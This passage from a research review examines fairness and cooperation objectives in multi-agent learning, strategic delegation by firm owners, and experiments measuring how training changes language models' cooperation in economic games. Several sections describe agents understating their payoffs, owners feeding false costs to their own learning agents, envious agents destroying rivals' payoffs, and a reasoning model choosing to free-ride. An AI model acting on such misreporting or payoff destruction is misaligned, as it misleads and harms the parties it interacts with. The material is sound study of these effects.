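where k is the weight on the agent's own payoff and ρ controls the preference for equality. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls far below 0 only the lower payoff counts. With equal weights and ρ = 0.2, payoffs of 10 and 2 score 4.8 and payoffs of 5 each score 5.

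They trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. The agents used estimates of future payoffs, whereas those of Hughes and colleagues compared rewards already received. Each objective had ten training runs:

| Objective | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality (1 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and equality combined | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
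| Envy and guilt | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Group total | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Own payoff | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Putting more weight on the partner made agents clean more. A stronger preference for equality made them share the work and apples more evenly, but hardly changed how much they cleaned overall. Agents that put almost all the weight on their partner divided the work and apples very unequally. Agents also learned more slowly with the combined objective, and they tended not to punish free-riders.

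Zhang and colleagues kept payoff and fairness apart in a repeated ultimatum game. Each Q-learning agent had one table for its own payoff and another for a fairness reward, which it received whenever both players earned the same. It chose the action with the highest value of

(1 − ω) × payoff estimate + ω × fairness estimate

where ω is the weight on fairness. The fairness reward raised the share of even offers from about 85% to nearly 100%.

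Responders reacted less predictably. They mostly demanded 5 tokens at a low ω, accepted 3 at a moderate ω, and demanded 5 again at a high ω. At moderate weights, proposers already offered 5 because of their own fairness reward, so a responder's willingness to accept 3 only mattered when a proposer offered 3 by chance. Suppose the fairness reward is worth 2 tokens. In a single round, accepting 3 scores 3(1 − ω), while refusing makes both payoffs zero and scores 2ω, so refusing is better only when ω is above 0.6. This fits the simulations, where responders mostly accepted 3 at an ω of 0.5 and mostly demanded 5 at 0.8.

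In another version, only the responder had a fairness reward, and the proposer remembered only its own last offer. With no weight on fairness, both agents settled on 3 tokens. With enough weight, the responder's refusals moved the selfish proposer to 5, even though the proposer's objective never changed. Similarly, in Fehr and Schmidt's calculation, envious responders raise a selfish proposer's offer.

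### Equality by lowering everyone

At ω = 1, the responders chose all three minimums about equally often, because a failed deal, which gave both players zero, counted as just as fair as 5 tokens each. One of the minimums was 8, so roughly a third of the even offers must have failed. Grupen and colleagues found the same weakness in their measure, under which a team of slow pursuers that never catches anything is perfectly fair.

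Some agents destroy payoffs to achieve equality. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed the button even though they gained no apples, while selfish agents had no reason to press it and did not.

The same problem can make a fairness penalty hurt the people it should help. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, a version of PPO with an added penalty for gaps between groups. PPO is a common training algorithm that limits how much behaviour can change in one update. One part of the penalty measures the gap in average rewards over the last game, and the other measures the gap in the rewards the agents expect in future.

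In one test, three agents in a simulated hospital direct patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. Up to 300 patients arrive each day, and some have a mobility impairment. The penalty applies to the reward gap between patients with and without an impairment. FEN and SOTO in the table are earlier methods for training fair agents.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between groups |
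|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on future gaps | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on past gaps | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

The first Fair-PPO setting narrowed the gap slightly with almost no loss in performance. The second narrowed it by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO had a larger gap than either but treated more than twice as many patients as plain PPO. The second Fair-PPO hospital hardly seems the fairest of these for impaired patients, since many of them would go untreated.

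Some objectives that reward equality can also reward making one agent worse off without helping any other. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent's objective falls when someone ahead of it gains a token, so the agent can benefit from destroying that token. A penalty on the gap between groups has the same flaw, because lowering the better-off group's rewards reduces the gap. The product of payoffs and the formula of Wei and colleagues avoid this flaw because they always rise when one agent gains and nobody loses. However, they can still be higher for a more equal division with a much smaller total.

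### What agents must know about each other

An agent must be able to detect inequality to respond to it. In the ultimatum game, a responder that knows the sum can easily work out the proposer's payoff from the offer. In the grid games, Hughes and colleagues showed every agent the smoothed rewards of all the others. Xu and colleagues' objective requires an estimate of each agent's expected payoff, and La Malfa and colleagues calculate their penalty centrally.

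These arrangements suit a developer who trains the whole group. Agents with different owners would often have to rely on each other's reported payoffs, and an agent could gain by understating its own. This would reduce the other agents' envy, so they would impose fewer fines, or increase their guilt, so they would give more away. None of these experiments tested agents that could misreport their payoffs.

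### Disagreement about what to equalise

Even with full information, different fairness terms can favour different outcomes. In the earlier choice between 5 tokens each and an unequal split of 6 and 9, the agent that would get 6 prefers the equal split if its envy weight is above 1/3. The agent that would get 9 prefers the equal split only if its guilt weight is above 4/3, which is more than Fehr and Schmidt allow. Two agents with identical weights could therefore disagree, whereas both would choose the unequal split if they maximised the product.

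La Malfa and colleagues offer three definitions of fairness to choose from. Demographic parity requires equal average rewards for two groups. Conditional statistical parity requires this only among agents that share a legitimate characteristic, such as patients with the same medical priority. Counterfactual fairness requires that an agent's expected reward would stay the same if its sensitive characteristic, such as an impairment, were different.

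A group average can also hide inequality between individuals. In a berry-growing game where half the agents moved at half speed, FEN produced the smallest gap between slow and fast agents but the most unequal distribution across individuals. It also had the lowest average rewards, because its agents ate the berries until few were left.

Economists have not settled these questions for people either. In a later survey, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) discuss whom people compare themselves with, how they weigh equality against efficiency, and whether they punish to reduce inequality or to take revenge. Their original formula compares a player with everyone else in the game and leaves out intentions, so a low offer counts the same whether the proposer or a random device chose it.

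It also counts only what players earn within the game. De Jong and colleagues describe experiments in which people offered less to partners who were already wealthy and accepted less from partners who were poor. An agent that considers only how the 10 tokens are split would offer wealthy and poor partners the same amount.

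## Whether owners would choose cooperative objectives

In most experiments on prosocial and equality-seeking agents, the researchers set every agent's objective. In a market, each agent usually works for its own principal, the person or firm that chooses its objective. A principal that cares only about its own payoff would not include fairness or a rival's payoff in the objective unless doing so earned it more.

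Such an owner can do better by giving its agent a goal slightly different from maximising the owner's payoff. Rivals adapt to what an agent does, and the different goal can push them towards choices that suit the owner. If nobody reacted to the agent, the owner would do best by telling it to maximise the owner's payoff. Thomas Schelling pointed out the value of such commitments in 1960. John Vickers and other economists applied the idea to firms in the 1980s, and it became known as strategic delegation.

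### Spiteful agents in quantity competition

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each lets an agent decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. Each agent maximises

own profit + t × rival's profit

where t is a prosocial weight that the owner chooses. If the rival produces q₂, the first agent's best output is

q₁ = (1 − (1 + t) × q₂) / 2

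Two selfish agents (t = 0) each produce 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

If only the first owner can change its agent's weight, its best choice is −1. The term with q₂ then disappears from the formula, so the agent produces 1/2 whatever its rival does. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 1/4. The first firm earns 0.125 and its rival 0.0625. The owner benefits because the rival produces less, not from the rival's loss as such.

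An owner who chose a weight of 1 would earn nothing if its rival stayed selfish. The agent would maximize the two firms' total profit, which is highest when total output is 1/2, and would leave all the production to its rival.

| Weights of the two agents | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| −1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.0625 |
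| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.25 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.094 and 0.094 |

If both owners chose −1, each agent would produce 1/2, the price would be zero and neither firm would earn anything. Each owner would then want a weight closer to zero. When both weights are −1/3, neither owner can gain by changing its own choice, but each firm earns about 0.094, less than if both weights were zero, so the owners face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

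Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found the same pattern when owners pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales. Their managers maximise

a × profit + (1 − a) × sales revenue

Revenue doesn't include costs, so a manager with a below 1 acts as if production were cheaper than it is and produces more. If each unit costs 0.5 in the example above, both owners set a to 0.8, and each firm's profit falls from 0.028 to 0.020.

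A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no strategic reason to distort its manager's goal. Fershtman and Judd proved that the distortion also disappears as the number of firms grows. They left out contracts that reward a manager for a competitor's profit, partly because such contracts could illegally help firms collude.

### Why the sign changes in price competition

Selfish owners can prefer a positive weight when their agents set prices. Suppose two firms sell different but competing products at no cost, and each sells

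1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

When one firm raises its price, the other gains customers and can profitably charge more too. Because the rival will follow, an owner wants its agent to set a higher price than would be best if the rival's price stayed fixed. A positive weight leads the agent to do this, since it counts the customers it loses to its rival as a benefit.

| Weight of both agents | Price | Profit of each firm |
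|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The owners settle on a weight of 1/3. Both would earn more with a weight of 1, but then either could gain by making its own agent less generous.

If only one owner can choose a weight, its best choice is about 0.26. This raises its own profit from 0.444 to 0.446 and its rival's to 0.460. The rival gains more because it can charge a little less than the firm that led the price increase. In quantity competition, by contrast, the owner that commits first gains at its rival's expense.

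Fershtman and Judd reached the same conclusion with contracts that penalise sales. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more collusively when they choose prices. So even when owners are willing to choose a cooperative objective, the result may not be good for everyone. Here the two sellers cooperate with each other, and buyers pay 0.75 instead of 0.67.

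### Whether others can observe the objective

All these gains depend on the rival's reaction. Suppose the first owner in the quantity example secretly sets its agent's weight to −1, and the rival, expecting a selfish agent, keeps producing 1/3. The first agent still produces 1/2. The price falls to 1/6, and the owner earns 0.083 instead of the 0.111 it would earn with a selfish agent. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers know each other's contracts, and point out that owners would want them to know.

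Results on the evolution of preferences depend on the same condition. Güth and Yaari started this line of work in 1992 with a model in which players act rationally on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Selection, rather than an owner, determines the objective, and it can still favour players who want something other than their own payoff.

*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) found that the outcome depends on whether the players' choices are strategic complements or substitutes. Prices in the example above are complements, because a higher price from one firm makes the other want to charge more. Quantities are substitutes, because higher output from one firm makes the other want to produce less.

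DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, review a later result that covers both cases. Let each player's payoff be

x × (1 + κ × y − x)

where x is its own choice, y is the other player's choice, and κ measures how y affects the player. The only evolutionarily stable weight on the other player's payoff is then κ / (2 − κ). With κ = −1 this is the quantity example, and the stable weight is −1/3. With κ = 0.5 it is the price example, and the weight is 1/3. Selection thus leads to the same weights that profit-seeking owners would choose. The stable weight stays below 1, the value that would maximise the players' total payoff, though it approaches 1 as κ does.

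A fixed positive weight does less well in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish partner defects regardless. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent altruistic enough to always cooperate would earn 0 against a selfish partner. But an owner could choose an objective with a guilt weight of 0.5, which subtracts half of any lead over the partner. Exploiting a cooperator then scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. Two such agents can cooperate and earn 3 each. If the agent sees that its partner is selfish, it expects defection and defects too, so its owner does no worse than with a selfish objective. If it can't see the partner's objective, it may cooperate with a selfish agent and earn 0.

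DiGiovanni and colleagues cite two 2001 papers, one by Ok and Vega-Redondo and one by Ely and Yilankaya, which found that evolution moves play away from the ordinary selfish equilibrium only if players have information about each other's preferences. That information may be hard to get, since a player can often gain by pretending to have preferences it lacks.

In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible preference, not just a weight on the other player's payoff, and showed that when preferences are visible, only those that lead to efficient outcomes can be stable. Suppose everyone in a population earns less than they could. A newcomer can behave like the others when it meets them, but cooperate when it recognises another newcomer. It does as well as the others when it meets them and better when it meets other newcomers, so it spreads. Theorists call this the secret handshake.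 This argument would rule out the weight of −1/3 as stable, because two players with that weight both earn less than they could.

### Agents that ignore their rivals' objectives

Even a visible objective has no strategic value against a rival whose action is fixed. If the rival in the quantity example has committed to producing 1/3, the first owner can do no better than have its agent produce 1/3 too. When DiGiovanni and colleagues added such fixed actions to the evolutionary model, preferences that take others into account could still persist. A population that always played the selfish equilibrium could also persist, and neither could reliably displace the other.

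They then penalized players for complexity. In a single game, a fixed action is simpler than working out the best response to each opponent, so even a tiny penalty makes the selfish equilibrium the only stable outcome. Across several games, a player with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while a player with a preference can apply it to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 players facing two games. When the penalty for each extra stored action was large enough, the populations usually settled on a single weight for both games.

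That weight was sometimes negative. When the players' choices helped each other in one game and hurt each other equally strongly in the other, and both games were equally common, the populations became somewhat altruistic. When nine games in ten were harmful, they became spiteful and had nearly the lowest total payoffs in the experiment. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for extra actions may look unrealistically large compared with the penalty for reasoning.

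They suggest that AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning might develop such preferences too, because training often favours simple policies. They did not test this. An agent's training environment would also have to resemble the model, including its assumption that agents know each other's preferences.

### Owners who mislead their own agents

Learning agents may react to a rival's objective without seeing it, because they respond to the behaviour it produces. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied owners who enter their costs or preferences into a learning agent and let it play a game repeatedly. The agents are no-regret learners, so in the long run each does about as well as the best fixed action would have. They have no model of the other agents and never try to punish or reward them.

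An owner can nevertheless gain by lying to its own agent about costs. In the quantity example, suppose production costs 0.5 per unit. If both owners report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36, or 0.028. If one reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4 rather than 1/6. The other agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and the dishonest owner's true profit rises to 1/32, or 0.031.

When both owners can lie, both report a cost of 0.4 and each earns only 0.020. These are the same profits as in Fershtman and Judd's model, because a manager who gives profit a weight of 0.8 and sales a weight of 0.2 also acts as if a cost of 0.5 were 0.4. The owners no longer need to publish a contract, since the agents discover the effects of the false costs through play.

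Lying to an agent can also produce cooperation. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, the first owner's payoffs work out as follows:

| First agent's action | Second agent plays left | Second agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom always pays the first owner 1 more than top, so an agent given the true payoffs learns to play bottom. The second agent's best response is left, which leaves the first owner with 2. Because the second agent would respond to top with right, the first owner would prefer to commit to top, and can come close to doing so by overstating one of its payoffs for that action. If it reports 5 instead of 1 for the top left cell, its agent plays top half the time, the second agent plays right three quarters of the time, and the first owner's true average payoff rises to 3.

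The second owner then also has a reason to misreport. In the resulting near-equilibrium, the first owner gets close to 3 and the second close to 4, and both are better off than if they had told the truth. Neither agent's reported objective includes any concern for the other side.

In games of pure conflict, such as variants of matching pennies, Kolumbus and Nisan found that one owner could gain by lying if the other was honest, but when both lied strategically, they earned the same payoffs as if both had been honest. Misreporting can thus raise the owners' payoffs, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on the game. Kolumbus and Nisan's proofs cover the long-run average of play, so an owner whose agent learns for only a short time might not see the same benefit.

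### Learning rules that outcompete selfish ones

Owners might also compare the results of different objectives and copy the most successful one. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulates this kind of competition between two learning rules. Each player's strategy is a set of probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A learner regularly considers a small random change to its strategy, and a selfish learner accepts the change only if it would raise its own payoff.

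The other rule, fairness-mediated team learning, switches between two objectives:

total payoff = own payoff + partner's payoff

fairness = −|own payoff − partner's payoff|

When the two payoffs are close, the learner mostly accepts changes that raise the total. As the gap widens, it becomes more likely to accept or reject a change based on whether it narrows the gap.

The main test was a donation game in which a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 2. From random starting strategies, only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner in each pair used the mixed rule, most pairs cooperated.

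The mixed rule is effective against a selfish partner because it makes cooperation conditional. If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the mixed learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If its partner takes advantage, the payoff gap grows and the learner tries to narrow it instead. It tends to learn to cooperate more when its partner does. Cooperation then becomes the selfish partner's most profitable response, and both players move towards it.

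Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner that pursued only the total payoff usually cooperated unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. One that pursued only fairness got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with the learner's own payoff instead of the total worked about as badly as selfish learning.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules spread through a population according to the average payoffs they earned. The winner depended on how long the players had to learn before anyone compared results:

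| Opportunities to revise a strategy | Result in the donation game |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | The mixed rule takes over |

An owner who judged its agent after a few updates would choose the selfish rule, because the mixed learner gives up payoff at first. With a long enough learning period, the mixed rule could spread even if only one player in a thousand used it at the start.

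The mixed rule also took over in the stag hunt and other prisoner's dilemmas, but not in every game. In some games, the highest total payoff requires one player to cooperate while the other defects. Selfish learners often reached such outcomes without help, though one could end up with much less than the other. The mixed rule would have made the payoffs more equal, but selection depended only on average payoffs, so fairness gave it no advantage. An owner that didn't know which side of the unequal split it would get might also care only about the average.

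The selfish learner in this comparison is rather weak. It considers only small changes and doesn't anticipate how its partner will adapt. Other selfish learners mostly cooperated, including pairs of LOLA agents and, under favourable settings, those of Barfuss and Meylahn. So the mixed rule's success doesn't prove that an owner must give up a selfish objective, since a better learning method might bring some of the same benefits.

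To see whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one. In both cases, participants earned the most money by cooperating in every round. Doing so also led to equal payoffs against the generous program, but to the most unequal payoffs against the extortionate one.

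Participants initially cooperated about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, the rate had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. A purely selfish learner should have learned to cooperate with both. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told participants beforehand that they were playing a computer, which McAvoy and colleagues take as further evidence that fairness mattered. However, a selfish person might also refuse to cooperate with a human partner in the hope of getting better terms, and give up that hope against a machine.

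### How people program agents to act for them

Real owners may not choose objectives as strategically as these models assume. *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) tested how 145 people responded to unfair offers when they acted directly, programmed a computer agent or gave instructions to another person. The proposer, a computer script that participants believed was human, had 20 lottery tickets and always offered 2 or 3.

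Each participant played an ultimatum game and an impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. Across the two games, people accepted 53% of the unfair offers when they acted directly, 37% through a computer agent and 38% through a human representative. The similar results for the two kinds of representative suggest that the change came from giving instructions in advance rather than from using a machine. De Melo and colleagues argue that people think more about social norms when they must decide on every possible offer beforehand.

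They describe this as increased fairness, but refusing an offer did not make the payoffs fairer in the impunity game. A responder who turned down 3 tickets got none, while the proposer still kept 17. In the ultimatum game, refusal made the payoffs equal only by reducing both to zero. The scripted proposer couldn't learn to make better offers, so the experiment measured people's willingness to refuse but not its effect on later offers.

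An earlier study by the same researchers found that people also programmed agents to make fairer offers than they made in person. But De Melo and colleagues cite work by Grosz and others in which people made their negotiating agents more demanding than they were themselves, and a study by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon in which programming an agent led people to decisions that were better for themselves. In the 2017 experiment, owners specified their agents' answers to every possible offer. Someone who gives a learning agent a general goal decides much less in advance and may not foresee which offers the agent will accept.

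## How training rewards change cooperation in language models

An owner can set a Q-learning agent's objective through its reward, because the agent starts with arbitrary estimates and no learned behavior. A language model has already learned patterns of behavior before it receives any reward, because it was trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing. In that writing, people keep promises, split bills evenly and resent cheats, and textbooks explain how defecting benefits the defector. Later training changes which of these patterns the model follows.

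After pretraining a model on text, developers train it further with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with ratings or rewards. Reinforcement learning has also produced reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers rarely choose these rewards with bargaining or public goods games in mind, but the training can still change how a model plays them.

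### Differences between companies and generations

Affonso compared 25 models and found that they perform similarly in games that mainly require skill. In coordination games, where players gain by matching each other, all the models succeeded between 62% and 85% of the time. Their competitiveness scores also fell in a narrow range. Affonso suggests that the models learned this skill from the mathematical and logical text that all companies use in pretraining. In social dilemmas, however, the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative one.

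Affonso found that which company made a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The average cooperation rate was 55% for six Anthropic models, 32% for six Google models and 28% for eight OpenAI models. But rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so the company alone is a poor predictor of how much a particular model cooperates. Affonso did not formally test the company effect because each company had too few models.

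Different opponents may also explain part of the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's larger and smaller models. The four larger models, which cooperated about 70% of the time, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The two smaller Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, also played against other language models, some of which almost always defected.

Comparisons between generations of small models are safer, since all of these models faced the same kinds of opponent:

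| Model line | Cooperation in successive generations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0), 28.5% (Gemini 2.5), 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's became much more cooperative. OpenAI's larger models had no steady trend, with 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore get a very different negotiator, even if it keeps the same instructions.

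The most cooperative models rarely cooperated after their partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in only 4.5% after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which gives its partner a reason to defect.

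Cooperation in dilemmas did not predict fairness in bargaining. When models had to name their share of a fixed sum, they asked for between 32% and 51% on average, whatever their cooperation rate.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

Several experiments in 2025 suggested that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first joined either a group with sanctions or one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that group's members.

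Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away. Each agent would finish the round with 52 tokens if everyone joined this group and contributed everything, or with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts explained the rules but did not suggest a goal.

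| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
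| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, and each contributed less than any of the other four models. o1-mini's contributions collapsed over the 15 rounds. In one explanation, it wrote that nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. The cooperative models gave reasons such as increasing the group's earnings or encouraging others to contribute.

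Payoffs followed contributions only loosely. Llama's groups contributed the most but earned less than GPT-4o's. With the same contributions and no punishments, Llama's agents would have earned about 51 tokens each, about 4 more than they did, so punishments probably account for the difference. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. All nine models gave more rewards than punishments. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game, people punished more often than they rewarded.

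*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that reasoning made models less likely to cooperate or to punish players who broke a norm. Groups that included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 earned less over repeated rounds, even when only some members reasoned. The title comes from research that found people give spontaneously and become greedier when they think it over.

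A third comparison, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had a similar result. It used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated.

These experiments compare models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. Llama and o1-mini, for example, come from different companies and had different training data and rewards. But within o3-mini alone, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 12.6. This is weak evidence that reasoning increases cooperation, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run with a lot of free-riding.

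Affonso's data include three closer comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than its standard model V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%). So reasoning before each choice did not consistently reduce cooperation in these newer models.

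That leaves open whether reasoning training makes models less cooperative. Turning off Haiku's thinking mode doesn't undo the training that taught it to think, so that training could have made Haiku less cooperative in both modes. OpenAI's early reasoning models may also have been unusual. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without rewards for reasoning, then test both versions in the same games.

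How much a model cooperates also depends on the game. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the experiment with sanctions, but it cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's dilemmas, so neither result alone describes how cooperative it is.

### What each training stage changes

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models using versions their developers had released from three stages of training: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 combinations of payoffs. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and instructed the models to aim for points over the long run.

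Liu and colleagues also varied how much history the prompt contained, giving the models the last two rounds in some games and the last forty in others. Earlier work by Liu and others had found that a longer record can reduce cooperation, an effect they call the memory curse. The new experiment tested whether training makes this effect worse.

| Version of the model | Change in cooperation when it sees 40 rounds instead of 2 | Contributions when each token returns 0.8 to every player | Contributions when each token returns 0.4 |
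|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −1.2 points | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 42.2% | 31.4% |

The first column of results averages six two-action games, and the last two columns come from public goods games in which models saw forty rounds. After fine-tuning, longer records reduced cooperation in every model family, an effect called the memory curse. Most of the increase in this effect had appeared by the supervised stage, before training on preferences or rewards. The further change of 2.8 points was small enough to be due to chance.

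Memory had the opposite effect on Q-learners, which need some record of a defection before they can retaliate and so make cooperation worthwhile. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may differ because a longer record shows them more old defections. If a model cooperates less after seeing a defection, its partner may cooperate less in turn, and cooperation declines if neither readily forgives. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

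The trained models' lower cooperation was a poor strategy. With a 99% chance of another round, even a player that cares only about its own points has a strong reason to keep a cooperative partner. In the public goods game and the donation game, both trained versions earned less on average than the pretrained one.

The pretrained models' cooperation may not reflect human norms. Their contributions stayed between 57% and 60% even when the return on each token halved, and in the donation game they cooperated about 54% of the time at every payoff. A model that barely understood the rules and chose almost at random would produce similar figures. Burton-Chellew and Guérin made the same point about people who contributed when their partners were computers. Training may have improved the models' understanding of the payoffs as well as making them less generous.

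Tests with a single decision can miss how training changes cooperation. In a one-shot public goods game, models with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 points more than those with only supervised fine-tuning, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, these models also volunteered 2.7 points more often in a single decision but 7.3 points less often in repeated play.

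Later training can restore some cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A stage that rewarded the model for following instructions made it more cooperative in both single and repeated games. However, a longer record of play still reduced its cooperation more than it reduced the pretrained model's.

### One reward for a whole team

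These models' training rewards did not depend on how they treated other agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to work in teams that share one reward. A chief executive agent reads the task and chooses up to eight specialists to hire. The agents are copies of the same model and differ only in their roles and what they have read so far. They post on a message board, share files and can read each other's reasoning.

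The tasks came from 147 environments and included writing software, solving scientific problems and betting on sports. After each attempt, the training method added up the whole team's rewards and compared the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. If the team had done better than usual, the method made every agent's output more likely, even for agents that had contributed nothing. In the terms used earlier, this is a prosocial weight of 1.

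Such a reward risks producing lazy agents, but in this case the teams' average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of training data to get a clear enough signal, and they don't know whether the method would work for teams of hundreds.

The agents also became more helpful to each other. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of team attempts early in training and in nearly 60% near the end. In one sports-betting task, a specialist noticed that a shared folder contained no model yet, asked the teammate responsible how it was going, and offered to help. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

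Zarov and colleagues then tested the model after different numbers of training steps, using games it had not trained on. Without punishment, agents contributed on average about half of their endowment to a public good at step 50 and 81% at step 100. Contributions fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 50–53% by the last steps, up to step 200. Agents at every stage started generously, but from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97%.

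In the stag hunt, the hunt succeeded only if at least six of eight agents chose the stag, while choosing the hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Over training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Groups coordinated in almost all of their three rounds early in training, but in about half by the end. In one game at step 180, only four agents chose the stag in the first round. One of them then reasoned that it would need five others to join it next time, which seemed too risky, so it planned to take the hare.

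As training went on, agents wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more about self-interest. Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Agents kept cooperating where others could enforce it or where it benefited them within the game, but did so less where cooperation depended on trust.

The stag hunt fits this reading well, since an agent that doubts the others will hunt the stag has good reason to hunt hare. The public goods results fit less well. Contributions without punishment ended about where they had been at step 50, so they appear to decline only when measured from their peak at step 100. Punishment also made a large difference from the start, so later training did not create the agents' response to it.

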